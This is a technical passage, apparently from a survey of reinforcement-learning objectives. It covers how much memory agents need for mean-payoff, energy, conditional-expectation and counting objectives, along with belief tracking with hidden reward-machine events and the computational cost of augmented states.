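The owner in the last example could stop at about 100 nodes because she minded only gaps of more than 100 steps. Suppose instead that her robot earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it charges, and that she wants the highest long-run average from a robot that keeps returning to the charger forever. A robot that charges once every k steps averages (k − 1)/k, which is 0.99 for k = 100 and 0.999 for k = 1,000. A robot that charges at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on charges only 20 times in the first million steps, and its average approaches 1, which is higher than the average for any fixed k.

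No robot with a finite memory can match that. If it has m memory nodes and makes no random choices, it must charge at least once every m steps. Otherwise it would return to a node without having charged in between, and then repeat the same working steps forever. Its average is therefore at most (m − 1)/m. Randomness can partly replace memory here. A robot that charges with probability 0.001 at every step needs no memory, is certain to charge infinitely often and averages 0.999. But any robot with finite memory still charges at some fixed positive rate, so its average stays below 1. To reach 1 it would have to charge less and less often, for example with probability 1/t at step t, which requires keeping track of t.

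No discounted or average reward on a finite augmented state recovers the optimum of an objective that has no optimal finite-memory strategy. A finite-memory strategy, as defined in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011), is a policy on a finite augmented state. In a finite MDP, some policy that depends only on the current state maximises the discounted or the average reward. Augmenting a finite MDP with finite memory gives another finite MDP, so each of these rewards has an optimal policy that is a finite-memory strategy, and that policy is not optimal for the objective.

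The robot's task is a small case of a mean-payoff parity objective, which combines the long-run average reward (the "mean payoff") with a parity condition. A parity condition gives every state a number and, in one common version, requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. If the charger is numbered 0 and every other state 1, the condition requires the robot to charge infinitely often. *Energy Parity Games* (2010), which deals with games against an opponent, cites an earlier result that optimal strategies for these objectives may need infinite memory, although they consist of several memoryless strategies. In the example these are "work" and "charge", and the robot needs memory only to decide when to switch.

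The same work uses finite-memory strategies that come within any chosen ε of the best value. So if an owner asks for an average strictly above 0.99, the robot can achieve it with finite memory, for example by charging every 101 steps.

### A battery that must never run out

In other combinations, the agent needs an exact count. Suppose a robot starts with an empty battery and must eventually leave its charging station for good. In each step it either charges, which adds one unit, or works outdoors, where the battery gains one unit from a solar panel with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses one. The battery must never fall below 0. This combines an energy objective with a parity condition.

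A robot that knows its exact charge succeeds with probability 1 by charging at 0 and working at every other level. After each charge it has a one-half chance of never returning to 0, so it charges twice on average. A robot with finite memory can't succeed with probability 1. To be sure of leaving the station for good, it would eventually have to enter a group of nodes in which it never charges, and from there a long enough run of losses would empty the battery.

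The shortfall can be tiny, though. If the robot charges m times and then works forever, it fails with probability 1/2ᵐ⁺¹, which is about 0.001 for m = 9. More generally, *MDPs with Energy-Parity Objectives* (2017) proves that finite-memory strategies can be optimal up to ε by tracking the energy level only up to a threshold that depends on ε.

*Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs* (Dantam and Mayr, 2024) replaces the parity condition with the requirement that a second quantity have a strictly positive average. Whenever it is possible to succeed with probability 1 under this objective, a finite-memory strategy can do so. The robot could alternate between charging and working, so that its battery never falls below 0 and it works half the time. In the worst case, the memory must be exponentially large in the size of the environment, even if the strategy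 may randomise.

### The total beyond which the best action stays the same

An agent may need to track only part of a running total's range, even when the total can grow without limit. In the threshold task without negative payments, for example, it can stop counting at 3. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) finds a similar cutoff for a less obvious objective, the expected total given that the run reaches a goal. An engineer might use this objective to ask how much repairs cost on average when a particular failure occurs.

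In their example, a coin sends the agent to one of two places. In the first, it receives a reward of r and reaches the goal. In the second, it can stop, which takes it to the goal with whatever it has collected, or play on. Every play has a one-half chance of adding 1 to its total and a one-half chance of ending the run in failure, and failed runs don't count. If the agent plays n times and then stops, its expected total given success is

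r + (n − r)/(2ⁿ + 1)

For r = 1, this is 0.5 if the agent never plays, and 1, 1.2, 1.22 and 1.18 if it plays one, two, three and four times. The best number of plays is always r + 2, so it depends on r even though the agent can no longer receive that reward once it is in the second place.

The objective is a ratio of two averages, so the designer can handle it the same way as parcels per hour. She guesses a value θ, then scores every successful run at its total minus θ and every failed run at 0. At a total of w, stopping is worth w − θ, and playing once more before stopping is worth (w + 1 − θ)/2. The agent should stop as soon as w is at least θ + 1. For r = 1 and θ = 1.22, it stops at a total of 3.

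As the total reward w grows, the agent loses more by failing, while the further reward it can expect stays the same. Above some total, called the saturation point, the best policy therefore maximises only the probability of reaching the goal. To compute such a point, Baier and colleagues take each action that lowers this probability and divide the extra reward it brings by the drop in probability. They then add the largest quotient to an upper bound on the best conditional expectation. In the example the quotient is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

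All totals at or above the saturation point can share one state, so a finite memory loses nothing, though it can still be large. If r is 2ᵏ, writing it down takes only about k binary digits, but the agent has to count to 2ᵏ + 2. In Meggendorfer's shortest-path problem, the corresponding limit is where the budget runs out.

### Totals that can rise and fall

These arguments fail when rewards can be positive or negative, because a high total can fall back into the range where the agent's choices depend on it. Piribauer and Baier (2019) prove in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights* that the best policy for a conditional expectation can then need infinite memory, and that its value can be irrational.

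A later construction shows how complicated the dependence on the total can become. It uses linear recurrence sequences, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the k terms before it. An example is

u₀ = 1, u₁ = 0.6, uₙ₊₂ = 1.2uₙ₊₁ − uₙ

The sequence continues −0.28, −0.94, −0.84, −0.08, 0.75 and so on. Its n-th term is the cosine of n times an angle of about 53.13°. This angle is not a rational fraction of a full circle, so the signs never settle into a repeating pattern.

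Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, build an environment in which the best action at a total of w depends on the sign of u_w. It contains two states, s and t. Let d(w) be the difference between the best achievable results from t and from s when the total is w. From t, the environment moves on with probability |αᵢ|, where αᵢ is the i-th weight in the recurrence, and lowers the total by i. It then returns to t if αᵢ is positive and goes to s if αᵢ is negative. From s, it does the reverse. With the remaining probability, the run ends in the same way from both states. The differences therefore satisfy

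d(w) = α₁d(w − 1) + … + αₖd(w − k)

which is the recurrence itself. Swapping the two states is what makes negative weights possible, since probabilities can't be negative. The weights may be too large to serve as probabilities, so Piribauer and Baier first shrink the sequence in a way that leaves all signs unchanged. Another part of the environment sets the first k differences to the first k terms.

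Each run begins with a phase that raises the total in steps of 1 to a random level w. The agent then chooses between t and s, and it should choose t if u_w is positive and s if it is negative. No agent with finite memory can follow this rule for the sequence above, because an agent that sees the same increase at every step must eventually repeat its choices in a fixed cycle, and the signs of u_w never settle into one.

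### What Positivity-hardness implies

The Positivity problem is to decide whether all terms of a given linear recurrence sequence are at least 0. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this for every sequence, although mathematicians have been looking for decades. Even for sequences in which each term depends on the previous six, an algorithm would bring a major breakthrough in number theory.

A problem is Positivity-hard if an algorithm for it would also solve the Positivity problem. In the environment just described, one can calculate the exact result of always choosing t, and some other policy beats it if and only if the sequence has a negative term. So a general method for deciding whether the best policy exceeds a given number would also decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative.

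Piribauer and Baier prove Positivity-hardness for several objectives with positive and negative whole-number rewards:

- the probability that the total satisfies an inequality, such as being at least 3;
- the CVaR of the total;
- the probability that the total never falls below 0;
- conditional expectations like the one in the coin example.

Computing quantiles of the total is also Positivity-hard, so this hardness affects both the threshold and tail-risk objectives when a task has no fixed length. If the number of steps is fixed, there are finitely many totals, and the backward recursion on the stock still gives the exact answer.

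These results show only that the MDP problems are at least as hard as the Positivity problem, so they don't rule out algorithms for the MDP problems. A proof that the Positivity problem has no algorithm would rule them out, but even if it has one, the MDP problems might not.

Piribauer and Baier's 2019 paper gives a method that approximates the best partial and conditional expectations to within ε, in time exponential in the size of the environment but polynomial in the number of correct digits. Other researchers have approximated the best probability that a total falls below 0.

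Suppose the objective is the probability of some event, and the best policy's total leaves the range from −N to N with probability p. An agent that copies this policy until the total leaves the range, and acts arbitrarily afterwards, has a probability of success at most p lower, because its behaviour differs in at most a fraction p of runs. For example, if the total rises by 1 with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 otherwise, the chance that it ever climbs 20 above its starting point is about one in a million. This bound is not enough for CVaR, because a rare run can have an enormous shortfall, which the designer also has to bound.

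### Discounted totals

Discounting limits the range of totals that matter, but infinitely many can still matter. Suppose that γ = 0.9, each reward is 0 or 1, and the agent wants its discounted total to reach a target. Future rewards add up to at most 10 after discounting, so an agent that is missing more than 10 can't succeed, and one that is missing 0 or less has already succeeded. At every step, the stock update divides the amount still missing by 0.9. If the agent is missing 1 and receives no rewards, the amount becomes 10/9, then 100/81. Each step produces a new fraction, and with suitable rewards the amount can stay between 0 and 10 forever.

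The loss from bounded memory is easy to limit for an objective that changes gradually with the return, such as the expected shortfall. The earlier error bound for planning 100 steps ahead also holds for an agent that tracks its stock exactly for 100 steps and then ignores it. The Lipschitz condition that Ávila Pires and colleagues impose on endless runs guarantees this kind of gradual change. The probability of reaching a target can change abruptly, since a reward worth 0.0001 can turn a failure into a success.

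### Counting pickups and deliveries

Some tasks need unbounded memory even though they involve no reward totals. For example, no finite automaton can implement a rule that gives a robot a reward of 1 at the end if it has made as many deliveries as pickups. The reason is the same as for the coffee requests that each need their own cup. A run of i deliveries balances a history of i pickups but no other number, so the automaton needs a separate node for each number of pickups.

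The robot itself has to count only if the environment sets the number of parcels. If the robot decides how many to pick up, it can pick up one and deliver one, which takes a single bit of memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on a task where the environment sets the number. A cell in a grid shows the letter A for a random number of visits and then changes to B. The agent has to visit A until the change, then B, and then another cell, C, as many times as it visited A.

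Their counting reward automaton is a finite automaton with one or more counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Its next node and reward depend on the current node, the latest event and whether each counter is at 0. A transition can also increase or decrease a counter by a fixed amount. For the letter task, the first node adds 1 for every A, and B leads to a second node that subtracts 1 for every C and gives a reward of 1 when the counter reaches 0. With two counters, such a machine can simulate any computer program.

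The product state now includes the counter values, which can be infinite in number. Bester and colleagues therefore limit the length of a run, so each counter can be at most the number of steps times its largest increase per step. Under this limit, an ordinary reward machine could replace the one with counters by using one node for each combination of node and counter values, so the practical advantage of counters is a smaller description.

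The algorithm also uses the counters to speed up learning. An action has the same effect on the environment whatever the counter values are, so after each real step the algorithm can compute the reward and next count for every possible node and count, and learn from all of them at once.

On a version of the letter task with an extra letter, this method needed far fewer steps than reward machines did. But the reward machine baseline used a separate machine and policy for each number of As, so part of the gap comes from learning the same skill repeatedly. A second task was to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. The counting automaton needed three nodes besides its final ones, while the reward machine grew with the largest possible amount of mail. When the task was to deliver exactly one item, which requires no counting, the two methods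 learned about equally fast.

The loss from counting only up to a limit depends on how often the count exceeds that limit. If the cell changes with probability 1/2 after each visit, an agent that can count to 10 fails in at most one run in 1,024. There is no uniform distribution over all natural numbers, though Bester and colleagues describe the number of As as having one. If such a distribution existed, an agent with any fixed limit would almost always fail.

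### Remembering a route

A robot that has to leave a maze by the route it came in on must remember the order of its moves as well as their number. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) give the automaton a stack, a list from which it can read and remove only the latest entry. On the way to the treasure, the automaton adds each move to the stack. On the way back, it removes the latest entry whenever the robot makes the opposite move. A stack is more powerful than one counter but less powerful than two.

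With four directions, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks of up to ten moves. A robot that sees only the top entry has to distinguish five cases, counting the empty stack. This is enough in the maze because the top entry determines the next move home. The unbounded memory is in the machine that computes the reward, and the robot's policy stays finite.

The experiments support showing the agent only the top of the stack. Robots that saw only the top entry learned to fetch the treasure in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while robots that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest. Counting automata did no better, partly because they had to encode the route as one huge number through repeated small additions, which probably ran into the time limit. On the letter task, where one counter is enough, the best counting agent did about as well as the agent that saw only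 the top.

In another test, an agent touched eight moving balls and then, for each one in reverse order, had to touch a ball marked 0 or 1 according to whether its number was even or odd. The agent with a stack machine learned this on both maps. A recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, improved on the smaller map and failed on the larger one. The task doesn't need unbounded memory, because four even and four odd balls allow only 70 possible sequences. The result is evidence that a ready-made memory is easier to use than a learned one. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, handle tasks with counting differently, by building reward machines on a specification language that has its own memory.

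An agent can also do worse if it sees only part of the stack. In a test that Varricchione and colleagues designed to show this, there are one to five paint stains, and the stack holds one entry for each. Requesting i units of soap brings a penalty of i/(i + 1). One large request brings a smaller penalty than several small ones, so the agent should make one request for as many units as there are stains. If each unit removes one stain and all five numbers of stains are equally likely, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.71. An agent that sees only the top entry does best by always requesting five units, for a penalty of 0.83. The gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06 with two visible entries, 0.02 with three and 0.01 with four. In the experiment, agents did better the more entries they could see, and only the one that saw all five was optimal.

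Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top k stack entries are enough to act optimally. It computes the best values with the full stack and checks that all situations with the same state, node and top k entries have the same value and the same best actions. This is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for such situations to share an optimal action. With discounting, a longer way home has a lower value, so the maze fails the test even though the top entry is enough.

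The test also works only for stacks of limited height. A method that covered unlimited stacks would settle the remaining cases for these machines. If the designer discounts bounded rewards and the machine makes one transition per event, she can always limit the loss without such a method, because distant events hardly matter. Without discounting, no general formula can give, for every machine with two counters, how high the counters must go to keep the loss below one half. Such a formula could be used to determine whether any given computer program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

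## Objectives that depend on variables the agent cannot see

Every summary so far follows a fixed rule that the agent or its designer can apply to events as they happen. If the events are hidden, the agent can't apply the rule. A mining robot that can't tell gold from iron pyrite doesn't know whether it has finished the first half of the task "dig up gold and bring it to the depot". A car that reversed through a junction without seeing the traffic light may owe a fine that arrives only when it gets home. Both examples come from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

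### A belief about the state and the memory together

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent can't see. After each step, the agent receives an observation z, which has probability o(z | s′) if the new state is s′. The agent's belief b assigns each state a probability, given all its past observations and actions.

The belief update has two parts. After action a, and before the observation, the probability that the new state is s′ is the sum of p(s′ | s, a) · b(s) over all old states s. Bayes' rule then weights each s′ by how well it predicts the observation:

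b′(s′) = o(z | s′) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N

N is the overall probability of z, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1. The rule uses only the old belief and the latest step, so the agent can discard the rest of its history.

If the objective also requires memory, the agent needs a belief about pairs of a state s and a memory value m:

b′(s′, m′) = o(z | s′) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s, m) / N

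The sum includes only pairs (s, m) for which the step from s to s′ changes the memory from m to m′. Li and colleagues prove that a reward machine with hidden events is equivalent to a POMDP of this kind, whose hidden state consists of the environment's state and the automaton's node.

Suppose a cell contains gold with probability 0.5 and pyrite otherwise, and the robot digs there three times. All three digs bring up the same material, so the probability that the robot has gold is 0.5 after one dig and still 0.5 after three. A robot that treats the digs as independent calculates the probability after three digs as 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

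The same mistake occurs if the robot keeps separate beliefs about the cell and its cargo. After the first dig, the robot correctly believes that the cell is gold with probability 0.5 and that it is carrying gold with probability 0.5. But multiplying these beliefs gives probability 0.25 to the impossible case in which the cell is gold and the robot has none. The second dig then seems to raise the probability of having gold to 0.75. Under the joint belief, the impossible case has probability 0, so the second dig changes nothing.

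The error also shows up when later evidence arrives. If a laboratory reports that the cell contained pyrite, the probability that the robot has gold drops to 0 in the joint belief. Updating the memory separately can't do this, because the automaton has no transition from "has gold" back to "has no gold". Li and colleagues use a similar case to prove that no event detector, however good, makes independent updates correct in every POMDP.

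With the correct joint belief, a designer can replace each hidden reward with its average given what the agent has seen. This leaves the expected return of every policy the agent can follow unchanged, so hidden variables don't create objectives that rewards can't express. They do limit which policies the agent can follow, and they make the augmented state much larger.

### Three ways to track a hidden node

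Computing an exact belief requires a model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks. Li and colleagues compare three approximations that start from an imperfect detector, such as a sensor or a trained classifier.

- *Naive* rounds every detection to yes or no and moves the automaton accordingly. If a pyrite cell looks like gold with probability 0.6, the robot is certain after one dig that it has gold.
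- *Independent Belief Updating* keeps a probability for every node but treats the detections at different steps as independent. If the robot digs k times in a cell that it believes is gold with probability 0.3, its belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7ᵏ.
- *Temporal Dependency Modelling* trains a classifier to predict the node directly from the whole history, so the classifier can learn which detections repeat the same information.

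The agents received the true rewards during training but had to act without seeing the true events. The tests included gold mining, a car that had to fetch a package past a traffic light, a cleaning agent that couldn't see which of three chores were already done until it entered the kitchen, and a robot that had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The methods led to different behaviour in the first three domains.

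| Domain | Naive | Independent updates | Direct prediction of the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs at a pyrite cell and leaves for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |

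The driver is not penalized for reversing because the light is red less than half the time, so rounding always gives "no violation". In the kitchen, each chore is already done with probability 1/3 at the start. An agent that treats every step outside as a new chance that a chore is done believes after ten steps that each chore is done with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.98. Naive succeeds there by luck, because it rounds 1/3 down to "not done" and goes in to check.

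In all four domains, agents that predicted the node directly did about as well as an agent that saw the true events. Agents that did not use the reward machine made little progress in any domain. In all but gold mining, these agents were recurrent neural networks that had to learn what to remember. In the colour task, all three methods learned an effective policy, although only direct prediction tracked the node accurately on randomly generated runs. The trained agents could move closer to a pillar until there was no doubt they had reached it.

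The gold-mining test is easier than it looks. The map is the same in every run and the robot sees its position, so the best policy is to dig in a cell where digging has earned a reward before. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent sees the environment's state, also showing it the true events doesn't change the best policy, because what it has seen and done already determines the events. The traffic light and the kitchen are better evidence, since the state itself is hidden there.

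Direct prediction also needs the most preparation. The researchers trained the classifiers on 2,000 runs per domain, labelled with the true nodes, and a new task needs a new classifier. A general model can detect events without such training. GPT-4o recognised events in the traffic-light task nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier, but it classified each image separately, so its answers still had to go through one of the first two methods.

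### Paying an agent for what it believes

The true reward may be unavailable even in training. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward from the agent's belief about the reward machine's current node. When success is worth 1 and failure −1, the agent's reward at each step is the rise in its belief that it has succeeded minus the rise in its belief that it has failed. The method also learns the reward machine.

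Their beliefs take into account how rare events are. Suppose that 2 of the 108 cells in an office have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time. When it fires, the probability of coffee is only

(0.99 · 2/108) / (0.99 · 2/108 + 0.01 · 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Belief updates have a practical advantage over a fixed cutoff because they don't require choosing one. When detections were 80% reliable, an agent that counted every event with a probability above 0.7 learned the task, but with a cutoff of 0.9 it ignored every detection and learned nothing. In most of the main tests, which made the detector for the first required event unreliable, the belief-update method eventually did about as well as an agent with the correct reward machine. An earlier method that treated every detection as correct got worse as the noise increased.

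The update has the same form as Independent Belief Updating. Suppose the robot walks into a wall and stays in the same cell, and the coffee sensor fires on the first reading but not the second. If the sensor's errors are independent, the two readings cancel out and the probability of coffee returns to 2/108, or about 0.02. The independent update keeps it at 0.65, and the robot keeps the reward for its progress.

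False progress also accumulated in an experiment with unreliable detectors for coffee, the office and obstacles. The correct reward machine lets an agent succeed in a single step if it detects coffee and the office together, so the agent's belief that it had succeeded grew a little at every step. A run ended once the agent believed with probability 0.5 that the task was over. If 1% of the remaining probability shifted to success at each step, for example, the run would end after 69 steps even if nothing had happened. Agents that learned their own machine did better than agents with the correct one, because the learned machine shifted less probability to success by mistake.

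*Enabling Markovian Representations under Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, León and Malvone, 2022) examines when a designer can turn a task with hidden states and history-dependent rewards into an ordinary POMDP. An example in the paper shows that matching the rewards on every sequence of states isn't enough. An agent starts in state 1 with probability 0.3 and in state 2 otherwise, and can't tell them apart. It then passes through a third state and chooses which of the first two to enter, with a reward of 1 if it enters the one it didn't start in. Its best choice is state 1, which succeeds with probability 0.7. If the designer adds the starting state to the hidden state and also lets the agent's observations reveal it, the agent always succeeds, but with a policy that it can't follow in the original task. The designer must therefore keep any memory that the agent couldn't have computed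 out of its observations.

Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also require the rewards to match on the agent's beliefs, and prove that an optimal policy for the new problem is then optimal for the old one. However, their formula for these rewards multiplies the beliefs at successive steps as if the hidden states were independent, so it includes impossible sequences in which the same cell is gold at one step and pyrite at the next. In the gold example, the formula gives 0.875 if the reward is 1 for every sequence with gold at any step, and 0.125 if the designer sets the reward for the impossible sequences to 0. The guarantee thus applies to a problem with the wrong average reward, except where the product happens to be right, as in their own example, which has only one uncertain state. The belief about pairs avoids this error because it assigns zero probability to impossible sequences.

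### Costs that arrive later

If rewards or costs are hidden until the end, the agent doesn't know its stock. Bäuerle and Rieder considered this case in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2017), with expected utility of the total cost as the objective. They put the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost into the state, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP.

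In the coin game, suppose the agent doesn't learn whether the coin paid 0 or 2 until the game is over. Its policy then has to ignore the first payment, and every such policy reaches 3 with probability 0.5 and has a worst-half average of 1. Now suppose the agent gets a hint about the payment that is right 80% of the time. After a hint of 2, playing safe reaches 3 with probability 0.8, and after a hint of 0, gambling reaches it with probability 0.5. The overall probability is 0.65, compared with 0.75 for an agent that sees the payment.

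The agent needs the whole distribution of its stock. After a hint of 2, its expected stock is 0.8 · 2 = 1.6. An agent that stored only this number would conclude that playing safe leads to 2.6, which is below 3, and would gamble instead, lowering its chance of reaching 3 from 0.8 to 0.5.

Searching over b works as before, because the expected shortfall for each b is an expected utility. With the hint, the best b for the worst-half average is again 3, and the best policy scores 1.3, compared with 1 for an uninformed agent and 1.5 for a fully informed one.

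An exponential utility makes the problem much smaller because the agent does not need the distribution of the total reward. For each hidden state, it stores the average of e^(−λ · total) over the histories that end there, weighted by their probabilities. When it receives a reward r, it multiplies this number by e^(−λr).

### A designer who sees more than the agent

When a goal is objective in the sense of Bowling and colleagues, the designer may see more than the agent does. If the agent can see its rewards while it acts, each reward is evidence about what only the designer sees, so the belief update should include it in the observation z.

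An example that Li and colleagues use for a different purpose shows how much seeing the rewards can matter. The hidden state is one of two and stays fixed for the whole run, the observations reveal nothing about it, and the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches it. Over ten steps, an agent that cannot see its rewards can only guess and earns 5 on average, while one that sees them learns the state from the first reward and earns 9.5 on average.

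The timing of a reward therefore matters in a way it doesn't for an agent that sees everything. Suppose there are two cells, each containing gold independently with probability 0.5. Each dig has a reward of −0.1, and finding gold in either cell or both earns a single reward of 1. If the designer gives the reward for gold at the end, the robot's best policy is to dig in both cells, for an expected total of 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. If she gives it as soon as the robot finds gold, the robot can stop after a successful first dig, which happens half the time, for an expected total of 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6. Each history earns the same total under both schemes, but the early reward makes a better policy available.

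Sometimes the agent can get this evidence only by breaking the rule. Suppose the party robot must not serve alcohol to minors, but the guests move around, so their tables no longer identify them. A penalty tells the robot that a guest is a minor only after it has served the drink. The designer could instead give the robot the guests' ages or a way to ask for them. A penalty that arrives after the last decision, like the fine for running a red light, doesn't help the agent during the run.

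Li and colleagues use rewards only to adjust the policy during training and do not give them to the agent as inputs. The trained agent can therefore work without a designer watching it, but it cannot use the evidence that the rewards contain.

### Continuous beliefs and undecidable questions

The belief in the gold example is a single number, but a belief about 10 states and 9 nodes consists of 90 probabilities. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, so a table can't have a row for every belief. Tasks of fixed length can still be solved exactly. A plan that specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations has an expected return that is linear in the initial belief, so the best achievable return is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. But even with only two actions and two possible observations, there are 2³¹ (about two billion) plans for five steps.

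Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The problem is undecidable even for an agent that observes nothing, such as a robot in a dark maze whose moves sometimes fail. Its policy is a list of moves. A planner can try all lists of one move, then all lists of two moves, and so on. It will eventually find a list that succeeds with probability above one half if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end.

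This task needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the robot has reached the exit, so the difficulty comes from the robot's hidden position. If the robot could see its position, an ordinary MDP algorithm would compute the best probability exactly. Discounting makes the problem easier to approximate, because a planner can ignore everything beyond a certain step and bound the loss.

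## What larger states cost in computation and data

Adding memory can take a lot of computation and data even if the agent sees everything and needs to remember only a bounded amount. Suppose an environment has 100 states, each run lasts 50 steps, and each step gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 10. The running total has 501 possible values, so the augmented problem has 100 × 501 = 50,100 states. Some objectives, such as the average of the smaller of two returns, need two totals. That gives 100 × 501², or about 25 million, states, and a third total would raise the number to about 12.6 billion.

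More precise rewards also enlarge the state space. If each reward is between 0 and 10 dollars, exact to the cent, a single total has 50,001 possible values and the problem has five million states.

### Budgets with many digits

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, ask whether a planner can avoid this growth. Each step of their MDP has a non-negative integer cost, and the problem is to decide whether some policy reaches a target within a budget with at least a given probability. For example, a traveller might ask whether some plan gets her from Copenhagen to Kyoto within 15 hours with a probability of at least 0.9.

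The obvious method adds the accumulated cost to the state. It only needs to track values up to the budget B, so its running time is polynomial in B. The running time is still exponential in the length of the problem's description, because each extra digit in B multiplies the number of augmented states by ten, and a budget of a billion takes only ten digits to write down.

Haase and Kiefer allow conditions that combine several budget limits with "and", "or" and "not", and they classify the problem as follows.

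| | The agent has no choices | The agent chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| No state can recur | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| States can recur | In PSPACE | EXP-complete |

PP contains NP, which includes many hard scheduling and routing problems. PSPACE contains PP, and EXP contains PSPACE. Mathematicians conjecture, but have not proved, that the problems in the top row have no polynomial-time algorithm. They have proved that no algorithm can solve every instance of an EXP-complete problem in polynomial time.

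The top left entry shows that the calculation can be hard even without planning. Suppose 40 coin flips decide which of 40 bills a household has to pay. The probability of staying on budget is the share of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible sets of bills that cost no more than the budget. If each bill is a whole number of dollars up to 100, there are at most 4,001 possible totals, so the calculation is easy. If the bills are arbitrary 12-digit numbers, almost every set can have its own total.

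These results are about exact answers. In a task with 50 steps and a budget of 10,000 dollars, a planner who rounds every cost up to a multiple of 2 dollars needs to track only 5,001 possible totals. Any plan that stays on budget with the rounded costs also stays on budget with the true costs. Rounding adds at most 100 dollars over the 50 steps, so the best plan found this way succeeds at least as often as the best plan for a budget of 9,900 dollars.

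### Formulas that need billions of nodes

The number of nodes in an automaton can grow even faster than the number of totals. A temporal logic formula of length n about the future can require a deterministic automaton with about 2 to the power 2ⁿ nodes. A nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next nodes for the same input, can need about 2ⁿ nodes for the same formula. Each node of the deterministic automaton represents a set of nodes that the nondeterministic one could be in, and 2ⁿ nodes have 2 to the power 2ⁿ subsets.

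For example, suppose a robot hears a list of codes, each with five binary digits, and then receives a parcel with a code on it. The run succeeds if the parcel's code was on the list. A short formula can express this by stating that at some time a code began whose first digit matches the first digit on the parcel, whose second digit matches the second, and so on. The formula's length grows only with the square of the number of digits. But when the list ends, the automaton needs a separate state for each set of codes that could have been on it. There are 32 possible codes, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets. With six digits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the robot saw the parcel first, it would only have to remember one code.

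The past-tense logic of Bacchus and colleagues avoids the second exponential, since each node records only which parts of the formula hold. It doesn't make this task easier, because a past-tense formula for the task would need at least 32 parts.

This growth is a worst case, and it matters most when an algorithm stores a separate value for every node. A program can wait to create each node until the agent reaches it, and a run with a list of ten codes reaches few of the 4.3 billion. A neural network could also receive the memory as 32 separate bits.

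### Rounding the stock

A planner has to round a stock that can take any value between two limits. Wang and colleagues assume that the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and round every reward up to a multiple of η, so the stock, here the amount still missing, takes only about 1/η values. Rounding raises the total by at most Hη in a run of H steps. Their theorem bounds the loss in CVaR by Hη/τ, but the factor 1/τ is unnecessary, because lowering every outcome by at most Hη lowers the average of the worst outcomes by at most Hη. With 50 steps, a grid of 5,000 values keeps the loss below 0.01 at every risk level.

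Planning time grows with 1/η², because the planner may have to average over 1/η possible rewards for each value of the stock. Halving the rounding error therefore quadruples the planning time.

With discounting, rounding the rewards isn't enough, since dividing the stock by γ moves it off the grid. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, round the stock itself after each step. If the grid points are Δ apart, the rounding error at step t counts for at most γᵗΔ from the start, and these errors add up to at most γΔ/(1 − γ). The resulting bound on the loss in CVaR is

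γΔ / ((1 − γ)τ)

In their test problem, γ is 0.9, Δ is 0.044, and all returns lie between −100 and 0. The bound is 0.4 for τ = 1 but about 40 for τ = 0.01, so it guarantees little when τ is small.

The method also provides a better check on the loss. If no reward is positive, planning with the stock rounded down gives a value that the resulting policy is certain to reach, and planning with the stock rounded up gives a value that no policy can exceed. The policy's loss on the problem at hand is therefore at most the difference between the two. Muni and colleagues computed both values on finer and finer grids, and the difference vanished.

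### One step of experience for every memory value

Because only the environment is unknown, one real step can teach a learning agent about every memory value, as in the letter task with counters. The agent therefore doesn't have to visit all 50,100 augmented states many times.

*Reward Machines* (2020) calls this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines. Suppose the robot in the coffee task brings coffee in a quiet step while somebody is waiting. It receives 1, and the machine moves to "nobody waiting". From the same step, the algorithm can also work out what would have happened if nobody had been waiting. The bell would have been just as likely to ring next, the reward would have been −1, and the machine would have stayed in "nobody waiting". The algorithm learns from both versions. The imagined step has the same transition probabilities as the real one, so the standard convergence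 proof for Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from single steps, still applies.

The method works with any algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have taken. With a neural network, the programmer adds the imagined steps to the stored experience the network learns from. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) reports that ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, by contrast, doesn't use the machine's structure and needs more data.

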